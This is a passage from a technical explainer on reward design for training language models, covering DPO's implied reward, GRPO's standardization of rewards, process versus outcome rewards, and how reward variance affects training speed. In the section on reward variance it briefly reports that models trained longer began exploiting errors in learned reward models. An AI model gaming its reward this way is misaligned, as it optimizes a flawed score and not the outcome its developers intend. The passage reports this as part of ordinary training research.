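Scaling the reward changes this policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling the reward raises this to 88%, as halving β would. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the better answer, whatever the scale.

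### A separate constant for every prompt

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies both exp(r(x,y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Conversely, by the formula for r, two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ only in β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Under a KL penalty with fixed β and π_ref, the rewards equivalent to r(x,y) are therefore those of the form r(x,y) + f(x).

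Each prompt is a starting state, and f(x) is in effect the potential at that state. The comparisons of whole trajectories discussed earlier required all starting states to share one potential. Here people only compare answers to the same prompt, so the potential can differ between prompts. f(x) can't be determined from these comparisons, but the best policy doesn't depend on it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to skip the reward model. The standard model of comparisons depends only on the difference between two rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels, and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

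1 / (1 + exp(β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)))).

DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the data. The policy then implies a reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is the member of the class with Z(x) = 1. In the example with two answers, this reward is 0.38 and −0.62 instead of 1 and 0.

In theory, DPO and ordinary RLHF have the same optimum, but they can still produce different models. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries of forum posts with reference summaries, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and those from PPO, a common policy-gradient method, won 57%.

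The constant f(x) can matter for other uses. If a company shows an answer only when its reward is above 0, f(x) affects which prompts get answers. It can also interfere with learning from numerical ratings, for instance if raters are more generous on some prompts than on others. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting the ratings themselves with fitting the differences between ratings for the same prompt. Taking differences removes the bias from the constants but can make the estimates noisier, so neither method is always better for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

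In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues extend the class to rewards on single tokens, and count two as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. The reward that DPO implies for a token is then

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the optimal value function, including the penalty. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level post to a management position. The rewards implied by a DPO model singled out the false phrases, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is only one illustration, and such comparisons can't show which token people actually object to. The formula assigns the reward to the tokens at which the expected outcome changes.

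The cancellation requires predictable next states, so it can fail when a model uses tools. Suppose a model makes the same search in two separate runs and then stops, but only one run finds the answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, a judge prefers the successful run 73% of the time. DPO's formula gives 50% whatever the policy, because the model took the same actions in both runs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) therefore assume deterministic transitions when they analyse DPO in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*

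### Standardizing rewards within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training models to reason. The model answers each prompt several times, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for the others. Rewards of 15, 5, 5, 5 have a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33, which gives the same advantages. GRPO therefore ignores both the scale and the offset of the rewards for each prompt. (As *OR Else* (2026) shows, the formula in use adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so very small rewards do lose some of their effect.)

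Standardizing also changes how the scale of the rewards affects the KL penalty. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning, notes that GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss and not to the reward. Doubling the rewards weakened the penalty in the example with two answers, but it doesn't in GRPO, because standardizing cancels the doubling and leaves the penalty unchanged. Many developers drop the penalty when a rule-based checker supplies the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that such a checker, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the model's answers change.

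A designer who pays 10 for solving hard problems and 1 for easy ones gets no extra effort on the hard ones, because GRPO removes the difference. Instead, the balance between prompts depends on how often the model succeeds. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the update for a prompt is

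σ × (average direction for correct answers − average direction for wrong answers),

where σ is the standard deviation and each direction is the change to the model that makes an answer more likely. Without the division, σ² takes the place of σ. The table shows both factors for groups of eight answers.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Factor with division (σ) | Factor without division (σ²) |
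|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives a group of answers the most weight when they are evenly split between correct and wrong. Dividing by σ only narrows the gap, raising the weight of a group with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of that of an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, concludes that GRPO pushes hardest on prompts where almost all answers are correct or almost all are wrong, which is true of the single odd answer in a group but not of the group as a whole.

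GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, which changes the objective whenever improving on one prompt worsens performance on another. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of solving a prompt, instead of the average of p. Suppose the model can improve either from 50% to 60% on one prompt or from 5% to 13% on another. The first improvement adds more to the average success rate, but the second adds more to GRPO's measure (0.29 versus 0.20). If the model could learn to solve every prompt perfectly, the two objectives would have the same best policy.

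Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of dividing by σ on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. Very easy and very hard problems contributed 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. In 44% of groups of eight answers, all were correct or all were wrong, so the model learned nothing from them. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while training without the division stalled on them.

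Liu and colleagues regard the uneven weighting as a bias and remove the division in their version, Dr. GRPO. The scale of the rewards then matters again, and 15, 5, 5, 5 gives advantages ten times as large as 1, 0, 0, 0. They also remove a second bias, which comes from dividing each answer's loss by its length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage but one is ten times as long, each of its tokens gets a tenth of the penalty, so training favours the longer one even though both have a reward of 0.

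### Scoring steps and scoring answers

We can score each step of an answer by how much it changes the expected outcome, as RUDDER does for delayed rewards. Let V be the value function of some fixed policy, with V equal to the actual outcome once the answer is complete. A step from state s to state s′ scores V(s′) − V(s), so the scores add up to the outcome minus V(x), where V(x) depends only on the prompt x. This is potential shaping, so the process reward and the outcome reward define the same objective, even under a KL penalty.

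Scoring each step by V(s′) itself can change the objective. Suppose a model first chooses a plan and then carries it out. A safe plan always earns partial credit of 0.6. An ambitious plan earns 1 if the model carries it out correctly and 0 otherwise. The fixed policy chooses each plan half the time and carries out the ambitious plan correctly one time in ten, so V(x) is 0.35.

| Answer | Outcome | Total of changes in value | Total of values |
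|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 0.6 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Ambitious plan, correct | 1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Ambitious plan, wrong | 0 | −0.25 − 0.1 = −0.35 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |

Rewarding changes in value ranks the answers by outcome, but rewarding the values themselves makes the safe plan best, because it counts the plan's expected credit twice. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that using any policy's advantage function as the reward preserves the best policy, while using its action values can lead to a policy that loses at least a third of the highest possible return. They point out that language model developers often use action values as rewards.

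The best answer in the table starts with a step that scores −0.25. A learner must add up the scores for the rest of the answer to see that the ambitious plan is worth choosing, so this equivalence would fail under the myopic training described earlier.

The estimates of V in the middle of an answer need not be accurate, because they cancel. But the final value has to be the real outcome. If a learned model also supplies that value, the objective becomes the model's estimate of the finished answer's value. If a model instead predicts the score of each step directly, its errors may not cancel. In that case, Jia and colleagues bound the loss by 2H√(Cε), plus any loss from imperfect optimization, where H is the number of steps, ε is the average squared error of the scores, and C is the largest factor by which any policy can make a step more likely than it is in the data.

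Some process rewards set a different objective. If each valid step earns 1, a solution with nine valid steps and a wrong answer scores higher than a correct solution with three. Standardizing can cause a similar problem. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process version of GRPO standardizes the step scores and then adds up the scores for the steps that follow. Suppose two correct answers, one with two steps and one with six, each have step scores that total 0.6. The average score per step is 0.15, and subtracting it from every step leaves totals of 0.3 and −0.3. The longer answer now scores lower, for the same reason that a constant per step changed the best route through the maze.

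Sometimes a reward is changed in order to change the objective. A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and a reward based only on outcomes gives it full credit. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models by using each to choose the best of 500 solutions to each maths problem. The model trained on step scores did significantly better than those trained only on outcomes, however much data they had. Part of the gap came from checking only the final answer, which accepts faulty solutions, but training on step scores still worked better when a stricter model judged the outcomes.

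That advantage might come from information rather than the objective. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that a learner with only outcomes sees what happened at each step, but not whether the step was correct. Jia and colleagues prove that, when learning from a fixed dataset, this increases the amount of data needed by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. But the guarantee depends on how well the data cover individual states and actions. In text, the last state contains the whole answer, so covering every state means covering every possible answer. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for plain text than for a robot that can reach the same position in many ways.

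### Equal rankings, different training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Two perfectly accurate reward models can still train a model differently. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 under one reward model, and 1, 0.1 and 0 under another. Both rank the answers the same way, but GRPO gives the middle answer an advantage of 0.59 under the first and −0.59 under the second. The ranking of single answers doesn't determine the ranking of policies, just as the ranking of trajectories doesn't determine the ranking of gambles over them.

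Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how the gaps between rewards affect the speed of training. They focus on the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the answers the model currently gives to a prompt. They prove that the time it takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold.

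To test this, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several rewards on the same scale. A high-quality reward model served as the true reward. Three other rewards were learned from comparisons between answers, using the language model's own answers for all, half or none of the prompts and answers from an existing dataset for the rest. Another reward ranked answers the same way as the true one but had smaller gaps between their scores.

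| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, no own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Copy with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned reward raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the model began to exploit their errors. The second and third rewards in the table have almost the same accuracy on the dataset's answers, which is what benchmarks usually measure.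 But rewards like the third, which are accurate on those answers and inaccurate on the model's own, trained the model poorly.

Across the rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch, and accuracy on the dataset's answers had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy partly reflects the choice of rewards, since the perfectly accurate copy was built to have low variance. Razin and colleagues warn that this negative correlation may not hold in other settings.

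The variance also depends on the language model, so no single reward model is best for training all of them. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on a standard accuracy benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in the true reward.

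If a developer doesn't train on the reward but only uses it to pick the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.
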